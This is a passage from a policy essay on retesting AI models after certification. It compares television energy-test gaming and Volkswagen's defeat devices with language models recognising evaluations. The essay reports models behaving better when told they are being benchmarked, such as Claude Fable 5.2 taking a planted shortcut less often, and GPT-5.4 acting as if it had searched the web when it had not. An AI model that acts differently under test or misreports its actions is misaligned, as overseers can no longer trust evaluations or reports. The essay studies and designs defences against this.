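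A consent rule like Article 6 would have changed at least one of the 2026 cases, because Anthropic would have had to ask users before lowering Claude Code's default setting. The lower setting made answers faster but slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained the change inside the product, and most users stayed on the new default, but complaints continued until Anthropic reversed it. Users said they would rather have the higher setting by default and choose the lower one for simple tasks.

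However, the right to refuse an update could be dangerous if it applied to AI models. A television owner who refuses an update wastes a little electricity at worst. If a provider fixes a model that helps people make weapons, the customers most eager to refuse the fix would include those who want that help. An AI rule should let providers impose safety fixes without consent, but require them to declare each one so that they can't use safety as an excuse to switch customers to a cheaper model.

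### What a yearly test can still find

The nine incidents may make yearly testing look worse than it is. Companies write public accounts of faults that customers have noticed, and they usually repair those faults quickly. A change that nobody complains about can last as long as the model does, and it won't appear in a list drawn from such accounts.

Some harmful changes are popular. The users who tried GPT-4o's update before launch liked it, and a less flattering version might have stayed popular for months. Few customers will report a model for helping with a dangerous request or agreeing with a bad decision. A yearly test does not rely on complaints, and it has an 82% chance of coinciding with a change that lasts 300 days.

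A yearly test is also well suited to catching gradual changes. Suppose the share of harmful answers starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. Comparing each month with the one before is impractical, since detecting the first rise would take about 81,000 prompts on each side. After a year the share is 4.4%, and a comparison with the certification record takes only about 840 prompts on each side. This advantage comes from using the record, so a monthly test or a running total that used the same record could find the rise sooner.

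The stronger reason for a yearly evaluation is its depth. Specialists with time to probe a model might find out whether it has become better at guiding someone through weeks of laboratory work, which a hundred short questions a day can't show. This kind of change is also likely to last, because customers have no reason to complain about it. But this supports evaluating every important version once a year rather than a random sample, because with a 10% sample, the chance of testing a given version during a change that lasts 300 days is only about 8%.

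## Products that behave differently when tested

A product may respond to the test itself, so a tester who buys the right version from the right seller on the right day can still get a misleading result. The sixth probability in the chain, p₆, is the chance that a product behaves under test as it does in use. Buying anonymously off the shelf avoids special versions supplied to testers, but it doesn't raise p₆. If every unit on sale responds to the test in the same way, the tester's unit will too.

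A maker may cheat by adding a feature meant to detect the test. It may instead tune a genuine feature to a test it knows in advance, so that the feature does far more in the laboratory than at home. Sometimes nobody intends the difference in behavior, as when a language model learns during training to tell tests from real requests. Intent matters to a certifier choosing a penalty, but the test results may look the same in all three cases.

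### Televisions and the ten-minute clip

In 2015 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, measured the power use of new televisions and noticed that some sets' power use dropped sharply within the first minute of the official test video and stayed low. The US Department of Energy's test method uses this ten-minute video, and the results also determine whether a set earns the Energy Star label. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is your flat-screen TV gulping more electricity than advertised?* reports that the video has 260 scenes, or one every 2.3 seconds. Scenes lasted longer in the football game, comedy, drama and news programme that NRDC examined.

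Many Samsung and LG televisions had motion-detection dimming, which dims the screen's backlight or briefly turns it off when the picture changes rapidly. NRDC and its consultant, Ecos Research, tested two Samsung sets, one LG and one Vizio in a laboratory, using the official test clip and a clip of more typical material. According to NRDC's *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected*, dimming cut the LG set's power by 58% on the official clip but by only 13% on the typical one. The effect on the Samsung sets was smaller.

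A certifier who bought the same LG set from a shop and played the official clip would also have measured 42 watts. If the limit had been 60 watts, the set would have passed every year, however many units the certifier bought.

The official test also missed what happened when owners changed the picture setting, for example from "normal" to "sports". Testers tried this in shops on 21 models from six manufacturers. NRDC's *Are Leading TV Manufacturers Exploiting Weaknesses in the Federal Energy-Use Test* reports that only Samsung, LG and Vizio models switched off their energy-saving features in response, with little or no warning. This could raise energy use by 50% to 100%, or more. NRDC's measurements of one Samsung model show how the increases added up:

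| Condition | Energy use (kilowatt-hours a year) | Increase over the official result |
|---|---|---|
| Official clip, energy-saving features on | 142 | – |
| Automatic brightness control off | 228 | 61% |
| Brightness control and motion dimming off | 329 | 132% |
| Film clip in high dynamic range, a format with brighter highlights | 389 | 174% |

NRDC said no company had disputed its measurements, but LG and Samsung rejected its conclusions. Next TV's *Samsung, LG, Vizio Accused of Exploiting TV Energy Standards* quotes LG as taking "great exception" to the claim that it was exploiting a loophole. LG agreed that the government needed a new clip, and said it was updating its software to tell users that a new picture setting might affect energy use. Samsung replied that most people never change the default setting. Vizio did not respond. Gary Shapiro, the head of the manufacturers' trade association,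 accused NRDC of deception and said people do use the tested settings at home.

Samsung's reply matters for the cost because NRDC's estimate of $1.2 billion in extra electricity over ten years assumed that a third of owners change the setting. If only a tenth did, the estimate would fall to about $360 million. But the reply doesn't explain the LG result, because the gap between the two clips appeared with the default settings.

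It is harder to say whether any maker cheated. In a 2015 report quoted by Trusted Reviews, European laboratories said that some televisions seemed to detect a test, but that they had not proved it. Samsung answered that its dimming feature was a default setting that worked both in the laboratory and at home. The LG set's 13% saving on typical material suggests that such features do something useful. But NRDC (2017) found it odd that makers advertised dimming as an improvement for fast-moving pictures and then turned it off in sports mode. The evidence fits a real feature tuned to a known test better than a hidden test detector, and NRDC itself said that the practice might be legal.

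### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software in its diesel cars that recognised laboratory test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. According to NRDC's *Does VW "Cheatergate" Testing Issue Apply to Some of Our Televisions, Too?*, the cars could exceed the limit by up to 40 times on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when the scandal broke in September 2015.

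If a regulator had anonymously bought all 11 million cars from dealers and repeated the laboratory test on each one, every car would have passed. Sample size makes no difference when p₆ is zero. Engineers at West Virginia University needed only two Volkswagens to find the excess emissions, because they fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary routes. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.

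The televisions and cars may not have changed after certification, since they could have behaved differently in tests from the start. A sameness check would then have compared one laboratory result with another and correctly found no change. But a maker could also use a later update to add software that makes a product behave differently when tested, and the yearly test would then miss a real change.

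### How often language models recognise a test

When researchers ask language models whether a conversation is a test, the models are usually right. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best.

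OpenAI's own tests were even easier to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. It recognised unpublished tests as readily as public ones, often by their format, for example when the questions read like an exam.

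These figures show what a model can do when asked. Researchers read its written reasoning to find out whether it considers that it might be in a test without being asked. In 1.2% to 26.8% of its runs on two groups of alignment tests, which check for deception, cheating and similar behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

Figures for other models vary widely. *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues report a rise from 20% to 80% during training, citing that model's system card, the safety report published with it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 60% for this kind of awareness. But *Chain-of-Thought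 Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models it studied. A certifier would therefore have to measure recognition on its own questions instead of relying on a published rate.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counting these mentions gives only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones.

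### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal features, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on suspecting a test, though suppressing the features could also have had other effects.

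*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the clearest recent example, using a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. The sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, it shows how much a comparison of two versions can depend on the test's wording. Fable 5.2's rate was 23 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's without the sentence and 46 points lower with it.

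A model can also look worse when it recognizes a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six handled them correctly less often in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. One reason a model might behave worse in a test, according to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, is that it may comply with a harmful request if the consequences don't seem real.

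A certifier therefore can't correct for a model recognising the test by subtracting a standard amount from its score. In a few cases, evaluators may be unable to give a result at all. Kaplan notes that, according to a 2026 Anthropic report, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The comparison with certification does remove part of the problem, because the certifier tested the model then too. If a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests in tests and 94% in use, and a change lowers both figures by two points, the yearly test can still detect the drop. The danger is a change that appears only when the model doesn't recognise a test. In that case

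rise seen in the test = (1 − r) × rise in ordinary use

where r is the share of test prompts on which the model recognises the test and behaves as it did at certification. Suppose harmful answers rise from 2% to 4% in ordinary use. With the same false-alarm rate and power as before, the tester needs:

| Share of prompts recognised (r) | Harmful answers in the later test | Prompts needed on each side |
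|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 50% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 90% | 2.2% | about 81,000 |
| 100% | 2% | no number is enough |

This affects some kinds of drift much more than others. A model can't undo a server fault or restore lost numerical precision by detecting a test, so p₆ is close to 100% for those changes. The value of p₆ is least certain for behaviour the model can adjust, such as refusing requests, flattering users or taking shortcuts.

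### Settings that hide a change

A language model can also have a setting that affects test results, much like the televisions' picture setting. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and varied the harmful share. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than if all the advice had been correct, even when three quarters of it was harmful. They were clearly worse only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

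Nobody designed the model to pass. Its written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers, so it wasn't hiding bad intentions. Kaplan also checked whether the model's recognizing a test explained the results, and found as much drift on the most test-like questions as on the others. The experiment used deliberately harmful training on small models, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products. But customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a certifier that tests only the default setting could repeat the Energy Department's mistake. Testing both settings doubles the cost of the test but keeps it just as repeatable.

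### Secret and rotating questions

Keeping the questions secret stops a provider from tuning its model to them, but the model can still recognise a test, as GPT-5.2's results on OpenAI's unpublished tests show. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or checking whether the questions were fair. The certifier could publish each set of questions after its last use.

Changing the questions each year limits the damage from a leak but makes the results harder to compare. Suppose a model always answers the same half of a large question bank correctly and fails the rest. If the tester asks the same 200 questions each year, an unchanged model will get the same score. With a new random 200 each year, its score will change by more than about 10 percentage points one time in 20.

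New questions may also change the purpose that the model infers for the test, and Hsu and Arnesen found that such a change can shift its score substantially. The certifier would then record drift in a model that nobody had changed.

A certifier can avoid most of this cost by asking extra questions at certification, saving the model's answers, and rotating through those questions in later tests. Three sets of 1,140 questions would last most models until they are withdrawn, but would make the first test 3,420 questions long.

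Replacing an outdated test needs similar care. If the Energy Department had switched to NRDC's more typical clip, the measured power use of the LG set in the example would have risen from 42 watts to 87 without any change to the set. Certifiers would have to play both clips for a year to separate the effect of the new clip from a change in the product.

NRDC also proposed ways to keep the old clip. Horowitz (2016), in *NRDC Input on ENERGY STAR Version 8 TV Specification*, suggested limiting the credit for motion dimming to 10%. The example set would then have been rated at 90 watts, close to the 87 watts it used at home. The following year, NRDC recommended that testers turn the feature off unless new data supported it. Both methods are easy to repeat, but they work only for a feature that the tester can identify and switch off. Kaplan notes that researchers have made a language model act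 in a test as it does with users by adjusting its internal activity, but an outside tester can't do this to a closed model.

### Prompts from real use

A test made from real conversations is much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 judged these simulated conversations to be tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Some real requests, such as those for help with school assignments, also look like tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a model's behaviour in a test is still representative if the task would also make it suspect a test in ordinary use.

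OpenAI used the method to forecast how often its models would misbehave after release, in 20 categories. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI could compare the simulation with its usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

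The simulation's worst error concerned GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. This is a good reason for a certifier to send its prompts through an ordinary account instead of a laboratory copy.

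An outside certifier doesn't have OpenAI's conversations but could start from a public collection. With WildChat, a set of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An error that large would make the forecasts a poor basis for publishing a rate of harmful answers. It matters less for checking whether a model has changed, which requires the error to stay the same from year to year.

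Real prompts go out of date, so a test that reuses the same conversations every year gradually stops resembling what customers ask. Replacing them all each year would prevent a direct comparison with earlier results. The certifier could keep a fixed set to detect changes in the model and add a fresh set each year to estimate current behaviour. Neither set would reliably include the prompts that trigger rare failures, so the certifier would still need tests written specifically for dangerous requests.

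### Checking the test against field data

The road tests exposed Volkswagen because they measured the cars in use. The equivalent for a language model is to grade a sample of real conversations by the same rules as the test answers. OpenAI did this after each release to check its forecasts, and so discovered the size of the calculator error. Hsu and Arnesen say the company has also begun tracking the gap between its agent safety tests and real use.

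Field data is the least repeatable evidence, because customers never send the same mix of requests twice. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was on sale than between that model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. To get field data, a certifier would also have to rely on the provider to grade its own traffic or on customers who agree to share theirs.

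Field data is therefore most useful alongside a fixed test:

| Fixed test | Field data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The product has changed |
| Worse | Unchanged | The change affects requests that are rare in use, or the model now responds differently to the test |
| Unchanged | Worse | Customers are asking for different things, or the product behaves better under test |

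If performance gets worse in the field data but not on the fixed test, the certifier can send a sample of recent customer requests to the certified version, provided someone has kept it running or saved its weights. If the certified version handles them just as badly, customers' requests have changed. If it handles them well, the product has changed in a way the fixed test missed, either because the model recognised the test or because the test didn't cover the kinds of requests the product now handles worse.

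## Who could run such a scheme and what a failed test would lead to

A tester who finds that a model has changed can do little alone. Someone has to fund the testing, choose the tester and have the authority to act on a failure. In December 2026 several governments and private bodies were checking AI companies or preparing to. Most of the main schemes examined a company's documents or internal practices, and none drew released models at random and tested them as customers receive them.

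### Audits under American rules

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks this independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The auditor therefore examines company practice. A thorough auditor might test a released model to see whether the monitoring had missed anything, but the accord doesn't require such a test.

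The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", which is broader than checking controls. Companies that took this wording literally could have their auditors test deployed models without any new agreement.

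Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The rule applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety planning and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls, but the Act does not mention testing released models.

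An audit of records could still reveal a change that a yearly test would miss. The Act requires developers to explain how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new public report. Suppose a developer's rule is to publish a report whenever an update moves the refusal rate by at least two percentage points. An auditor who reads the year's internal test results might find that an update in March moved the rate by three points and that the developer published no report, even if it reversed the update in April. This works only for behaviour that the developer measured, and OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in April 2025.

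California and New York rely on documents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the state's requirements as a published safety framework, a transparency report before each release and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. Lawmakers in both states considered requiring audits. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended the state's bill to require yearly audits from 2030, which would have given the auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out this requirement, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final text also omits an audit requirement that earlier drafts included.

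A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could take on testing. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law gives this office rulemaking power. However, developers would probably challenge a rule that ordered audits, because lawmakers had removed the audit requirement from the bill.

### Powers to test in Europe and China

European regulators have the legal powers closest to what the proposal needs. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. An EU regulation from 2019 lets them buy samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use this power remotely for AI systems. An official could therefore open an ordinary account under another name and test the service. But the Act's requirements for most high-risk systems don't apply until December 2, 2027. The authorities also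 choose what to check mainly by risk, and no rule requires a set number of random checks each year.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model through the provider's endpoint or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act allows these evaluations only when the provider's documents are insufficient or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, so they are not routine retests. A voluntary code of practice under the Act sets out when providers need independent assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*.

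In China, providers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Under technical requirements published in 2024, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A chatbot that gave 990 acceptable answers out of 1,000 at registration and 910 after an update would still meet the requirement, even though its unacceptable answers had risen from 10 to 90. Officials may inspect registered services later, but the national rules don't require them to test a random sample of services each year.

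### A private certificate with quarterly tests

AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents, comes closer to regular testing of a product in use. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the certificate's sponsor and the American accountants' institute now offer it together with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls. The package includes technical tests of the agent and a retest every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain if the market grows.

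Quarterly tests would coincide with far more short-lived changes than a yearly test would. But a voluntary certificate covers only the companies that want one, and with a known timetable, those companies would know when to expect a test.

| Scheme | What it mainly examines | Test of the model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company practice | Not required |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Documents and company practice | Not required |
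| California, and New York from 2027 | Documents | Not required |
| EU, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Documents and company practice | Possible, chosen mainly by risk |
| EU, general-purpose models | Documents and company practice | Possible when the AI Office has grounds |
| China's registration | Documents and answers to test questions | Mainly before launch |
| AIUC-1 | Company practice and the agent's behaviour | Every quarter |

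### Keeping an audit current

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest proposal for audits that continue after release. They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and treat it as lapsed when an important condition no longer holds.

Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses 97% of dangerous chemistry requests. The finding might hold only while the weights, system prompt and chemistry filter stay the same. If the provider replaces the filter, the finding lapses immediately, and a short chemistry test can renew it. The auditor's findings on staff training or data security would stay valid.

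Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as company governance, in depth at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor endpoints and configurations continuously. A yearly random test would fit poorly into this plan as the only check on a model, but auditors could use it to verify that the automated tools were working.

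A finding lapses only if someone notices the change, so the scheme would still need anonymous purchases to catch changes the provider doesn't declare.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that tests of public products are too narrow, because an outside customer can't see whether a company protects its weights from theft or how it uses unreleased models internally. They want auditors to have secure access to confidential information. They propose four levels of assurance, and only at the highest, which isn't yet feasible, could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. A tester who buys access anonymously can already detect one kind of deception, in which a company shows its auditor a better model than its customers get.

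### Objections to outside assessors

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, supports outside assessment, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed schemes could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The law left employers much discretion over whether their software was covered, so a missing report didn't prove a violation. An AI certifier could avoid this problem by publishing the list of covered versions itself.

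A certificate could also shield a company from responsibility. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, describes a system in which the government sets safety standards, licensed private organisations verify AI products, and companies that volunteer gain a trusted label and legal clarity. Suppose a certifier approves a model in January, the provider weakens its filters in March, a customer suffers harm in June, and a test exposes the change in November. If the certificate were a legal defence until the failed test, it would protect the provider for eight months after the change. Any such defence should cover only the certified configuration, so in this example it should end in March.

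Auditors complain that the White House accord has too few rules. Desai says it doesn't define who may do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. The same firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without standards, careful auditors can lose business to careless ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies.

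Another problem is a shortage of testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can rigorously assess the most advanced models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* presents the delay before the Illinois audits begin as time to build that capacity. Until then, a yearly scheme could rely mainly on short checks that a model is still the same as the certified version.

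### Who pays and who picks the tester

CDT (2025) ranks assessments by their independence. A company's own staff have the best access but the least independence. A reasonably disinterested outsider can verify the company's claims, but is less disinterested if the company chooses and pays for the work.

Illinois leaves both decisions to the developer, with some safeguards. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because the developer can hire another firm the next year. Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the AI companies whose products they test.

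A provider that chooses its own tester can also benefit from luck. Model A, which fell just short of the standard in the earlier example, has about a one in three chance of passing each test. If its provider privately hires three honest testers, each with a fresh set of questions, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The provider can then publish only a favourable report. A scheme can prevent this by assigning the tester and registering every test before it starts.

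The best evidence for changing these arrangements comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where economists also ran the factory inspection experiment. Gujarat requires some polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, and the plants used to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly placed about half of 473 plants under different rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random selection of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

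Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if the auditors had picked numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

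The improvement also appeared in comparisons of the same auditors' reports under the two sets of rules, so better incentives are a more plausible explanation than better auditors. The experiment tested the changes mainly as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Copying only the random assignment, for example, might achieve much less.

An AI scheme could copy all of these measures. If a second tester repeated a random fifth of all tests, a tester who falsified one report would have an 80% chance of avoiding a repeat, but one who falsified ten would have only about an 11% chance of avoiding a repeat every time (0.8¹⁰). The repeat should take place on the same day as the first test, because the provider might otherwise change the model in between, but someone else can regrade the saved answers at any time.

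Testers have more room for honest disagreement when they test AI than when they measure smoke. For example, two testers may disagree about whether a vague answer on explosives is harmful. The scheme therefore needs fixed questions and written grading rules. Otherwise, repeat tests will lead to penalties for differences in judgement as well as for dishonesty.

A levy on providers could fund the pool. In the earlier example, checking 200 versions and fully evaluating the 17 flagged cost $2.1 million. An equal fee would be $10,500 per version, which a large lab could easily afford but might deter a small host. If providers paid in proportion to sales instead, one with 30% of the market would pay $630,000 and one with 0.1% would pay $2,100. Some labs may accept such an arrangement. According to Fathom, Anthropic has proposed licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping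 for a favourable evaluator.

The most practical arrangement would be for a public body to keep the list of released models, choose at random which ones to test, and manage the funding, while licensed private organisations run the tests. The public body would need the power to act on the results, because a tester can't order a company to fix its product.

### From a failed test to a decision

ENERGY STAR gives a brand owner 20 days to respond to a failed test. Six of the nine documented AI changes from 2025 and 2026 lasted less than 20 days. Under the same deadline, the provider would have ended each of those six changes before its response was due, even if a test had caught the change on the first day.

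The tester should confirm a failure within hours, using another account and questions held in reserve, before telling the provider. A provider that learns of the failure first can repair the model and pass the second test, even if the first result was correct. A laboratory testing refrigerators can keep a failed unit until the dispute ends, but an AI tester has only the saved answers and the record of how it obtained them.

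A dangerous failure can justify warning the provider sooner. If a popular model receives a million dangerous requests a month and its rate of harmful answers to them has risen from 2% to 4%, each day of delay adds about 670 harmful answers, and a 20-day wait adds more than 13,000. The tester should report such a failure as soon as it has enough evidence to rule out a simple mistake.

The response should depend on what the confirmed result means:

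| Result | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Changed, but still meets the standard | Record a new version, and ask why the provider didn't declare it |
| Changed, and no longer meets the standard | Require a repair and suspend the certificate |
| Unchanged, but doesn't meet the standard | Correct or withdraw the original certificate |
| Second test doesn't repeat the failure | Keep the case open and test again within days |

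The provider may have good grounds to dispute a failed test, since the tester might have used a setting that the certificate doesn't cover or graded a harmless answer as dangerous. An independent panel could compare the tester's saved answers with the provider's logs. A provider could also deny that its service produced an answer, so the scheme should require it to digitally sign every reply, which would prove where the text came from. Customers would receive signed replies too, so the signatures wouldn't identify the tester.

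Urgent safeguards should stay in place during the dispute, but fines and permanent withdrawal can wait until it is resolved. If the panel finds that the tester was wrong, the certifier should restore the certificate and publish the correction as prominently as the failure.

### Repairing a service that people depend on

When a refrigerator model loses its label, the units already sold keep wasting electricity. A provider can fix a hosted AI model for all its customers within hours, which makes a failed test more useful. But too severe a response can also cut customers off from the service entirely overnight.

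A hospital might use a certified model to summarise patients' notes, under a contract that requires the certificate. If the certificate were suspended immediately after a failed test, the hospital would have to stop using the tool or switch to a model whose mistakes its staff don't know. For a moderate fault, the certifier could stop the provider from selling the model to new customers as certified and give existing customers time to switch. For a severe fault, the provider could disable the dangerous function and leave the rest running. A complete shutdown makes sense only if the danger is serious and the provider can't isolate it.

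The fastest repair is often to roll back to the certified version, much as OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, so the provider has to keep that version ready to run. A rollback also removes any useful changes made since certification, such as a fix for a security flaw, so it isn't always safe.

A restored version can regain its certificate after a short check that it matches the certification record. A patched model is a new version, and the patch may cause a different problem. Suppose harmful answers rise from 2% to 4% after an update, and a patch brings them back to 2%. The patch also makes the model refuse 9% of harmless medical questions, up from 3% at certification. A retest that repeated only the failed questions would approve the patched model, even though it would give patients less help than the certified version did.

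The tester should run the whole short test on the patched model, which may take only a few hours through an endpoint. The certifier could then issue a provisional certificate for 30 days while specialists complete a fuller evaluation. Without a provisional certificate, a provider might delay an urgent repair because the patched version would be uncertified.

A host that fails a test should still face some consequence even if it repairs the model quickly. Otherwise, it could save money by serving a weaker copy for eleven months, restore the certified model three hours after failing, and have little reason to behave differently the next year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the state's maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has the same limits. Under a testing law with those limits, a host that saved $2 million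 a year from the weaker copy would still profit after its first fine.

The penalty should depend on how long the change lasted and whether the provider declared it. Providers that honestly report accidents should receive lighter penalties, since they often find faults that an outside tester would miss.

### Telling the public

Customers need to know which product failed, what changed, whether the provider has repaired it and when the problem may have begun. If a model passed a daily check on March 3 and failed on March 4, a company that used it to write software knows to review about a day's work. With yearly tests and no other records, it might have to review a year's work.

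The certifier should promptly publish a notice of any dangerous failure but withhold the prompts that caused it until the provider has fixed the model, so that people can't use them to get the harmful answers. The notice should stay public after the repair and show when it was issued and when the model was fixed, so that customers can judge the provider's record.

Publicity can discourage companies from joining. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), which the law firm Cooley wrote for its clients, warns that audit reports could show regulators where to look and become evidence in lawsuits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a similar problem with voluntary disclosure, in which a firm that documents its weaknesses takes on burdens that a silent competitor avoids. Under a voluntary certificate, a tested provider could appear in the news for a small failure while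 an untested rival sold a worse model and drew no attention.

Large customers could give providers a reason to join the scheme by refusing to buy uncertified models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A provider that stayed out to avoid bad publicity would then lose contracts with these customers.
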